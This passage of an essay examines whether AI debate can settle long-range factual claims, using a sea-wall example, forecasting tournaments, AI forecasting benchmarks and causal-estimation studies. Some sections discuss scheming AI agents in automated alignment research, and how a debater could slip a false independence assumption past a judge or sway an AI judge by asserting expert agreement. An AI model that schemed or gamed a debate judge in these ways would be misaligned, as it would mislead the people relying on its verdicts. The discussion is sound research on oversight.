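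In the same study, forecasters in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on proliferation gave an average of 5 per cent for the next 10 years and 11 per cent for the next 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 per cent. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' averages were 29 and 30 per cent for 50 years, and 40 and 42 per cent for 100 years, so knowing which group had the better record did not narrow the range of these longer-term estimates.

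If a nuclear attack had happened before 2007, the experts would have had the worse record, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year. A forecaster who always puts the chance at zero then has a 78 per cent chance of a perfect record after 25 years, although the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63 per cent. Until a disaster happens, a judge who weights forecasters by their records will therefore tend to favour people who underrate rare disasters. If sea level would start to rise fast only after decades of slow change, the same bias would help Bob.

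### Why older forecasts are so hard to grade

Very few other collections of long-range forecasts can be scored this way. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. Tetlock and colleagues later credited him with prodding them to write their paper.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Even a precise forecast could be awkward to check. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned looked up a 1967 estimate of the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000 and found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over.

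Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few exercises included a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so a high success rate might only mean the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never went back to check the results, which suggests the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Organisers also did not assign methods at random, so a difference in accuracy would not show that the method caused it.

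People arguing about long-range forecasting usually cite famous successes or famous failures. Muehlhauser's review gives a reason to discount both, since nobody kept the records that would show whether long-range forecasters have skill. For the same reason, the absence of good track records is weak evidence against such skill.

The evidence is better over shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill therefore seems to extend across most of a year, but forecasting to 2100 means looking about 90 times as far ahead as those superforecasters did.

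### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, FRI held a tournament in which 169 people argued about claims that would take up to 78 years to resolve. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe or of human extinction by 2100, and also answered questions that would resolve within a few years. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, which later mixed superforecasters with experts. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

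The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was close to a debate about uncheckable claims, though it had no judge, and months of argument between superforecasters and experts produced very little convergence. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a commentary on the results, the superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts on most questions, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The commentary adds that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there was limited evidence that they were as accurate on technical subjects or over long periods.

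If the people who did best on the questions that resolved early had tended to agree about 2100, a judge would have had some reason to side with them. But when FRI scored those questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

Nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, so near-term accuracy may still be related to long-run accuracy. But the judge could not use the records to decide which camp to believe. This resembles the nuclear war forecasts, where better and worse forecasters gave nearly the same figures for a century ahead. In both cases the judge can rank the forecasters but cannot use the ranking to get a better probability.

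### How good AI forecasters have become

AI forecasters are much better than they were when Tetlock's questions came due. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests AI systems every two weeks on up to 1,000 questions about future events. In its first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. By July 2026, FRI judged that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) in the newsletter Telling the Future, whose writer works with an AI forecasting company. In September an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

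Direct contests have also become close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a series between a team of professional forecasters at Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap was far from statistically significant. The four best individual forecasters were still people.

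People already use AI forecasting systems for distant questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, reports one system's estimate of the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After reading websites for about five minutes, the system answered 7 per cent and gave sensible reasons, such as the number of different viruses that cause colds. But its developers based their accuracy claims on markets and tournaments whose questions resolve much sooner.

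ForecastBench can eventually test such answers. For questions drawn from datasets, such as whether the number of protests in a country will rise, each system makes forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The benchmark began in 2024, so the three-year forecasts start to resolve in 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034. When FRI announced parity, none of the dataset forecasts made more than a year ahead had resolved.

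Questions from prediction markets don't show how accurate a system is about the distant future. Until such a question resolves, ForecastBench scores each system by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This is a reasonable stand-in when the question will resolve soon, because crowd forecasts get more accurate as the date approaches. For an event twenty years away, it would mostly measure agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy, a weakness of every scheme that scores forecasts against other forecasts.

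### What their short-range skill consists of

Whether forecasting skill will last over longer horizons depends partly on where it comes from. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models on 287 questions. The agents answered as if it were 1 July 2026 and could search only material published before that date. The best agent's Brier score was about 0.17, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 54 questions with a market price, the best three agents did slightly better than the market.

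On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 0.75 would also do worse than 0.5 on the quarter of questions where the event doesn't happen. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.19, close to what the leading agents achieved. The errors recorded in the agents' research logs are more worrying. Some agents preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, some followed a public consensus that was wrong, and some applied sound evidence to the wrong case.

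Searching for evidence improved every agent's score, and agents that read more pages gained more. Models do much worse without it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved market questions, with nothing else to read. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on recent events, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than always answering with the share of such questions that resolved yes. Newer versions were no better than older ones.

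Much of the short-range skill therefore seems to consist of finding and reading the latest evidence quickly. This helps with a question about next month's inflation figures, because last week's data are highly informative. It should help less with sea level in 2100, which today's evidence leaves much more uncertain. This is an inference, as neither study measured how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. A system that reads the whole literature on ice sheets in an afternoon might have an advantage on the sea-level question too.

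Skill also varies by subject. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sport and 0.102 on 34 geopolitical questions, while its successor Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitical questions. With so few questions, chance could explain part of the difference, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on one average score for every topic.

The usual forecasting methods have done worst on AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), based on conversations with FRI staff, says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. It counts among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Some of the experts replied that AI's abilities tend to advance together, so several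 years of surprises may reflect a single mistake, and forecasters could overestimate progress next. Others suspect that starting from historical rates, which works well elsewhere, fails for AI.

The judge can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that forecasters of advanced AI lack the resolved forecasts they would need to check their calibration. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mostly by language models and reviewed by people.

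### Training on outcomes that have already happened

Many questions asked 25 years ago now have answers, but developers can't easily use them to train a system to make distant forecasts, because a model trained on recent text has already learned the outcomes. Asking it in 2026 to forecast the fall of a government in 2010 tests its memory, and rewarding the right answer would train it to remember. Earlier research that Li and colleagues review found that telling a model to forget later events does not make it answer as if it had never learned of them.

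Developers therefore train and test on events that came after the model's training text ends. Some startups give their systems snapshots of past data and rerun old questions, changing the instructions each time to see what would have worked better. This method produces answers quickly, but only for events between the end of the training text and the present, usually a span of months. Sarfati and colleagues trained small forecasting models on questions of this kind, as did Yuan and colleagues. Such training does not reward a system for being right about 2050.

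Training on checkable questions may still help indirectly, because a model that learns to start from historical rates, avoid extreme probabilities and read a question's rules carefully would presumably forecast better at any horizon. But training could equally teach the model to assume that little will change, which works well for questions about next month and poorly for sea levels in 2100.

### Predicting what a policy would change

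Even a perfect forecast of the sea would settle only part of the argument for the wall, which also depends on how much damage the wall prevents. Conditional forecasts don't supply that figure, for the reasons that made Bob's pair misleading, but they are a step towards it. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the best human forecasters, and they were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

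AI systems have one advantage in holding common causes fixed, which requires a separate forecast for each combination of those causes. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No panel of people would make that many forecasts, but an AI system could make them all with little effort. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, but that no studies show how well it works.

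The clearest warning comes from shops. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, compared models that forecast sales with the same models' estimates of how sales respond to price. Shops often cut prices when they expect high demand, so low prices coincide with high sales partly because of the demand. Suppose a 1 per cent price rise really changes sales by β per cent. Let δ measure how strongly the shop lowers its price in response to demand ξ that the data don't record. In a simple version of the problem, a model fitted to past sales learns the effect

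$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(\xi)}{\text{Var}(\log p)}$,

where p is the price and Var measures how much a quantity varies. If β is −2, δ is 0.3 and demand varies twice as much as price, the model learns −2.6 and exaggerates the damage from raising prices. It will still forecast well, because the shop will go on cutting prices when demand is high. More data from the same shop makes the −2.6 more precise and no more correct.

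The test used simulated shops, where the true effect of any price change could be calculated. Some models also received instruments, which are variables that affect the price but have no other connection to demand. LightGBM and TabPFN are general-purpose prediction models, and Double ML is an econometric method designed to estimate effects.

| | Error in forecasting sales | Error in predicting the effect of a price change |
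|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.335 | 0.092 |
| LightGBM, with raw instruments | 0.306 | 0.153 |
| TabPFN | 0.353 | 0.094 |
| TabPFN, with raw instruments | 0.329 | 0.193 |
| Double ML | 0.362 | 0.046 |
| Assuming that price has no effect | | 0.144 |

Adding the raw instruments improved the forecasts but made the estimated effects worse than assuming no effect, so choosing a model by its forecasts would have meant choosing one with worse effect estimates. The pattern also appeared in real sales records for breakfast cereals. LightGBM made the best forecasts, but in 16 per cent of cases it predicted that a 10 per cent price rise would leave sales unchanged or increase them. Double ML's forecasts were less accurate, but it predicted a fall in sales every time.

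These models cannot read, so they could not have worked out why a shop cuts its prices, but a language model might. The experiment shows that a model can forecast well but estimate effects poorly, and that selecting for one skill can damage the other. It does not show that this gap exists in the systems likely to debate policy.

### Language models on the effects of real policies

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four language models on a benchmark of 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists have estimated with credible methods, such as randomised trials. The models answered under five kinds of prompt, ten times each, and were right 79.6 per cent of the time.

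That average combines two very different tests. In 14 cases, the models answered a yes-or-no question and were right 98.7 per cent of the time. But at least 13 of the 14 correct answers were no, so always answering no would have scored nearly as well. In the other 26 cases, the models had to say whether the policy caused an increase, a decrease or no significant change. Their accuracy was 69.3 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and ranged from 51.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.2.

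The prompts mattered as much. Asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy on the harder questions from 72 to 93.1 per cent. Adding a made-up claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect cut accuracy to 34.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. A debater might therefore sway an AI judge on this kind of claim just by asserting that experts agree, although in a debate, unlike in the benchmark, an opponent could challenge the assertion.

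GPT-5.2's score suggests that the best models can now identify the direction of most well-known policy effects. It doesn't establish whether they can work out an unknown one, because the policies He chose were prominent enough to be in the models' training text, and the answers could have been in that text too. A study's citation count did not predict accuracy, which He takes as a sign that the models weren't simply recalling results. But this is a weak test because all the cases were prominent.

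Knowing the direction of an effect is also not enough for the council. Everyone in the sea-wall debate agrees that the wall reduces losses. But if it saved 3 billion in a fast rise instead of 4, the break-even probability would go up from a third to a half, so the size of the effect can reverse the decision.

Testing a model on unpublished experiments avoids the problem that it may remember the results. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were about as accurate as those of human forecasters or better. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended. This is the strongest evidence that a language model can predict effects it has never read about. But the experiments mostly measured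 how people answered questions shortly after reading something, and GPT-4's training text contains many more opinions than comparisons of harbours with and without walls.

### A test that would decide

The evidence supports some of these steps much better than others.

| Skill on one kind of question | Carried over to | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Events weeks or months ahead | Events up to a year ahead | Yes, for skilled people |
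| Five-year forecasts by experts | 25-year forecasts on the same topic | Yes for nuclear weapons, with three countries that changed; on borders there was no edge to carry over |
| Near-term questions | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Unknown, and records have not separated the camps |
| Politics and economics | Progress in AI | No, so far |
| Ordinary questions | Conditional questions | No for AI systems in about 2025, with a newer test under way |
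| Forecasts of sales | The effect of changing a price | No for statistical models, untested for language models |
| Effects in short survey experiments | Effects of policies over decades | Untested |

A decisive test would measure whether the forecasters who do best on ordinary short-term questions also do best on the long-term effects of policies. A high average score on the long-term questions would not be enough, because the judge needs to know whether a forecaster's record is a good way of choosing whom to believe.

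Researchers could test this with models trained only on old text, for example text written no later than 1990. The models would forecast events of 1991, then events 25 years later, including Tetlock's questions about borders and nuclear weapons. They would also predict the long-run results of randomised policy trials that started after 1990, such as one that followed people's earnings for decades. The researchers could mark every answer today. If the true correlation between short-range skill and skill on the long-run trials were 0.5, they would need about 30 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

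Models trained only on text from before 1990 would be weaker than current systems because much less digital text exists from that period, so their failures might reflect poor general ability. Later material can also slip into the training data through reprints, corrected dates and modern introductions to old books. Thirty models trained on the same archive would share mistakes, so they would provide less information than thirty independent forecasters. All 25-year questions starting in 1990 cover the same period, and a single surprise can decide many of the answers, so researchers should repeat the test with several starting years.

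FRI is trying another approach with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play the game forward many times, so they see the results both with and without a policy. They can then ask AI systems ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same games and measure how well skill on one type of question predicts skill on the others. They could also test the effect of the time horizon by asking about outcomes ten or two hundred turns ahead.

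Forecasting the game Freeciv is easier than forecasting the world, but Astral Codex Ten argues that the gaps between the three kinds of question may be similar in both, which would make the game a useful first test. However, the game has fixed rules and a complete record of its state, so a system could learn causes there whose equivalents nobody has written down for ice sheets. A failure in Freeciv would be strong evidence against relying on forecasting records for causal claims, while a success would raise the judge's t by much less than a success on the long-run trials would.

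## Whether unverifiable judgment returns to the factual side

How far to trust a forecasting record is a judgment that nobody can check before the vote. The judge has already had to make several others like it, such as setting the starting credence in a fast sea-level rise at 0.4 and deciding whether, and how strongly, one glacier's ice loss bears on the sea level. Designers of debate separate facts from values in the hope of settling the facts, and a critic can say that these judgments show the separation has achieved nothing.

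Two people can agree on every fact that anyone can look up and still disagree about the wall, because they started from different credences or compared the present with different past cases. No measurement available before the vote will show which of them chose well. People make the same complaint about value judgments, but those are at least easy to recognise. If the judge says that the harbour district's poorer residents should count for more, voters know that they may disagree, whereas a starting credence of 0.4 looks like an expert's finding. On this view, the factual side is no firmer than the value side, and people are more likely to mistake its judgments for knowledge.

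### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific, meaning questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

One of his examples was low-level radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the response is linear, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit regulators then accepted, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming that by direct experiment at 95 per cent confidence would take about 8 billion mice. The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident is just as hard to test. Engineers could combine component failure rates to estimate a chance of about one in ten million per reactor per year, but they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor can fail. Testing the estimate would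 mean running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

A letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called the idea useful but argued for separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Scientists cannot yet tell how high the seas will be in 2100, and they will never be able to tell how high the seas would have been under a different climate treaty.

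Weinberg did not conclude that trans-scientific questions belong with values. He divided the controversy over building a supersonic airliner into three questions. The usual procedures of science could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer, since experts agreed that it does. Whether the engines' exhaust would affect the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific. Whether to build the aircraft on the available evidence was a matter for politics. He thought adversary hearings might help with the trans-scientific part because they push scientists to admit where knowledge stops. He complained that neither side in the quarrel over low-level radiation was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

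AI debaters have even less reason to say that a claim cannot be checked. Alice gains nothing by saying that nobody can know how fast the seas will rise, unless that uncertainty helps her case for the wall. The judge therefore has to ask what would settle each claim, and when.

Weinberg also acknowledged that the line is often blurred, and a single dispute can fall on both sides of it. Everyone agreed that if all the safety rods in a boiling water reactor failed just as its turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further protection. But experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once. In the sea-wall debate, too, the debaters agree on the losses for each kind of sea but not on which kind is coming.

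### The same evidence and opposite votes

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on more than debaters usually do. They accept the loss figures, and they accept that the chance of heavy ice loss on the glacier is 0.7 if seas will rise fast and 0.3 if they will rise slowly. Scientists then find heavy ice loss. The debaters differ only in their priors, the credences they held before this finding. Alice's was 0.4, so heavy ice loss takes her to about 0.61, as it took the judge earlier. Bob's was 0.1, and the same rule takes him only to

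(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21.

The break-even probability is a third, so Alice should support the wall and Bob should oppose it. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Alice's odds were six times Bob's before the survey and still are, because the finding multiplies both by 2.3. Any evidence whose strength they agree on leaves that ratio unchanged.

Their priors might have come from geology. Suppose researchers have described twenty past warm periods, and seas rose fast in eight of them. Alice counts all twenty and gets 0.4. Bob counts only the ten in which the ice sheets were about as large as today's. Seas rose fast in one of those, so he gets 0.1. The judge can look up both counts, but not which set of cases, or reference class, is the right one to compare with the present.

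Alice and Bob can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors cannot go on disagreeing once their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge between them. His theorem does not apply here because Alice and Bob have different priors by construction. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic.

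Something similar seems to have happened in the FRI project that brought worried experts and sceptics together to discuss AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the worried experts' was 20 per cent.

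### Should governments use probabilities of AI catastrophe?

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating the probability of AI existential risk, and people differ on which outcomes to include. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these numbers.

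Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The forecaster can count similar past cases, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and they think the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The forecaster can instead rely on a theory. This works for asteroids, because researchers can use the relation between size and frequency in thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, even though nobody has seen a large one. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. That leaves personal judgment, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while the superforecasters' median was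 0.38 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record could not show whom to trust about rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same, except that they never go below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster had the better average Brier score.

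This conclusion is too strong, because the calculation gives the two forecasters different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels, and about 80,000 forecasts are enough to tell them apart. The organisers need only roughly 800 if they score just the questions on which the two disagree, which are the ones where the better forecaster gives a probability below 1 per cent. A tournament could therefore catch people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but it would not show whether skill on those risks carries over to AI.

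In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence arrives. The sea wall example partly supports this criticism, because a council that refuses to state a probability and builds nothing is acting as if the probability were below a third. But this doesn't justify any particular number.

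Other defenders of forecasting add that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one, and that a changing forecast can be informative even when the event has no obvious precedent. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion. This illustrates the value of forecasts that resolve within months, but it is weak support for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if the event happened.

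The essay's strongest argument concerns legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. This is a claim about who should bear the burden of doubt, so it belongs on the value side. It is less helpful to a coastal city, because leaving the harbour without a wall endangers people who may not have agreed to the risk.

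AI debaters might not reveal this disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
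| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 per cent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but this agreement is poor evidence that 10 per cent is right. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written, shaped by the way developers train them. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7 per cent for a typical cheap model to 13 per cent for a typical expensive one. Kauk used a single English prompt, and a debater told to argue one side might give a different figure. Still, if two AI debaters both start from 10 per cent and argue only about the evidence since, the judge may never learn that informed people start anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. A developer can prevent this by requiring the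 debaters to repeat the argument from several priors taken from the human range.

### Judgment left in the subtasks

Debate is meant to avoid large judgments by splitting them into small ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question whether this is enough. They work at UK AISI, and one of them, Irving, helped propose debate. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

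Nobody can safely test that probability by releasing a dangerous agent and watching what it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as how honestly the agent answers test questions, and then decide how much they can infer about scheming from the result. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

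Splitting the task into parts does not remove the need for judgment. One part might be to decide how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to whether a different, more capable agent is scheming. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts will probably disagree about some of them. For the sea wall, one such part is choosing which warm periods are comparable.

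They accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open whether it is. The parts may have to be much easier. Suppose seas will rise fast if, and only if, three things happen in turn, and the best use of the evidence gives each a probability of 0.65, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of a fast rise is 0.65³, about 0.27. A judge who overrates each step by 0.15 gets 0.8³, about 0.51, and recommends a sea wall the evidence does not support. The error in the conclusion, about 0.24, is larger than the error in any of the parts because the judge overrated every step.

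Combining the parts is a further problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each suggesting that the next agent is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, together they are much weaker evidence, even if none contains a mistake.

The same thing can happen with ice. Suppose ten studies all report heavy ice loss, each as informative as the glacier survey. If they are independent, they multiply the odds of a fast rise by about 4,800 and raise Bob's probability from 0.1 to above 0.99. Now suppose all ten use the same ice model, and there is a one in ten chance that the model is faulty and shows heavy loss whether or not the sea will rise fast. The ten reports then multiply the odds by only about 1.25, and Bob's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.12. Together they are weaker evidence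 than one independent survey, because a faulty model would also produce ten reports of heavy loss. Seven reports of heavy loss and three reassuring ones would be better evidence, multiplying the odds by about 30, because a faulty model could not have produced the three reassuring ones.

The one-in-ten figure is also a judgment, although modellers can narrow it down by testing their model against past periods. Real dependencies are harder to find than this one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that they can exist within a group of papers even when no two of the papers are correlated, and that they come from shared methods, agents trained in the same way, and human reviewers' shared biases.

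They argue that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem, because Bob has to state how likely the subclaims are to be true together. But suppose a claim is true only if two subclaims are, and each subclaim has a probability of a half, but they are always both true or both false. The claim's probability is then a half, but Bob wrongly treats the subclaims as independent and says a quarter. His probabilities are consistent with each other, and the one he gives each subclaim is correct. Unless Alice knows the answer to one of the subclaims, the rules seem to give her no reward for exposing the mistake.

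Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on forecasts of correlated events, where the outcomes will show whether the agents combined them properly. They also suggest using techniques from safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. As a crude start, a judge can ask both debaters to list the assumptions each study shares with the others.

### Where unverifiable judgments differ from values

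Defenders of the factual side can reasonably reply that a credence is still judged against a fact. The ratio between Alice's odds and Bob's may never change, but more evidence can lead them to vote the same way. If a second, independent survey also finds heavy ice loss, Bob's credence rises to 0.38 and he should support the wall too. With twenty independent indicators of this strength, the chance that the two would still vote differently is only about 3 per cent. No number of surveys would reconcile two residents who disagree about how much a flooded home matters. Once the century is over, people can also see what happened to the sea level, and over many such questions they can learn which reference classes led to the best forecasts.

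This reply is strongest for claims that resolve late, although the correction may come after the vote. It also works for the average effect of flood warnings, which an agency can measure in one city before another city decides whether to use them, but not for their effect on a particular household. It fails for claims about what an unsigned climate treaty would have done. Evidence about parts of such a claim, such as how carbon dioxide warms the air, can rule out some answers, but no result will ever settle the claim itself.

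There is less evidence so far that narrower judgments are easier. FRI's worried experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of almost forty over how informative one indicator was, so narrowing the question did not bring them closer. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts find easy and other people find hard, with the experts' answers serving as ground truth. Narrowing looks most promising for average effects, because people can test some of the smaller judgments, such as whether two groups of households were comparable, against many cases. For claims that resolve late, its promise depends on whether the parts have precedents. For claims that never resolve, the hardest part usually remains after the claim is split, such as judging what other governments would have done under a different treaty.

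A judge can also inspect a stated prior and vary it, which works for all three classes of claim. After the heavy ice loss, the council should build if its prior was above 3/17, or about 0.18. Alice, whose prior is 0.4, and Bob, whose prior is 0.1, therefore only need to settle whether the right prior is above 0.18. Bob's figure comes from one fast rise in ten warm periods. If geologists reclassified just one more period as a fast rise, his prior would be 0.2, and by his own method he should support the wall.

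It can also expose priors that contradict a person's other beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1 per cent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that happened. The last two figures imply that the chance of catastrophe is at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated prior.

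When a council has to vote in the spring and has only one survey, its prior may decide the vote. Some scientists think this attention to priors is misplaced. One scholar surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* objected that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!" That is reasonable for a researcher who can wait until the data outweigh everyone's starting point, but the council cannot wait.

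Inspecting a prior does not correct it, however. If a claim never resolves, two people with coherent beliefs can state their priors, try different ones, and still disagree permanently. The critic is nearly right about such claims, which differ from values mainly in that evidence can still rule out some answers. For the other two classes of claim, the critic is right at the time of the vote but wrong in the longer run.

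### A verdict in three parts

If judgment remains on the factual side, the judge can at least label it. Following Weinberg's division of the airliner controversy, a verdict could list separately what the judge has checked, what the judge can only estimate, and what depends on values. For the sea wall, it might read as follows.

- **Checked facts:** The wall costs 2 billion. The glacier is losing ice heavily. Seas rose fast in eight of twenty past warm periods, and in one of the ten with ice sheets like today's.
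- **Estimated claims:** The probability of a fast rise is between 0.21 and 0.61, depending on which warm periods are comparable. The wall is worth building if the prior was above 0.18.
- **Values:** The council must decide how bad a billion in flood losses is compared with a billion in taxes.

The original case assumed that a billion of flood losses was as bad as a billion of taxes. If the council instead counts a billion of flood losses as w billions of taxes, the wall is worth building when w(1 + 3p) is more than 2, so the break-even probability is (2/w − 1)/3.

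| Weight on flood losses (w) | Break-even probability | Prior needed, given heavy ice loss | Whose credence supports the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.41 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | Alice's only |
| 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Alice's and Bob's |

A council that cares 30 per cent more about flood losses than about taxes should build the wall whichever side is right about the warm periods. It could settle the question of values first and find that it doesn't need to settle the factual one. It could not learn this from a single verdict for or against the wall.

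This makes the answer less clear for the council, which wanted to know whether to build and instead gets a range and a condition. People also interpret probabilities very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent, which bewildered experts.

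Readers may also mistake the range for a margin of error, but it only shows what follows from each debater's assumptions. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing credences with familiar events such as coin tosses and dice rolls. The judge could tell the council that on Bob's assumptions a fast rise is slightly more likely than rolling a six, and on Alice's a fast rise is slightly more likely than a coin landing heads.

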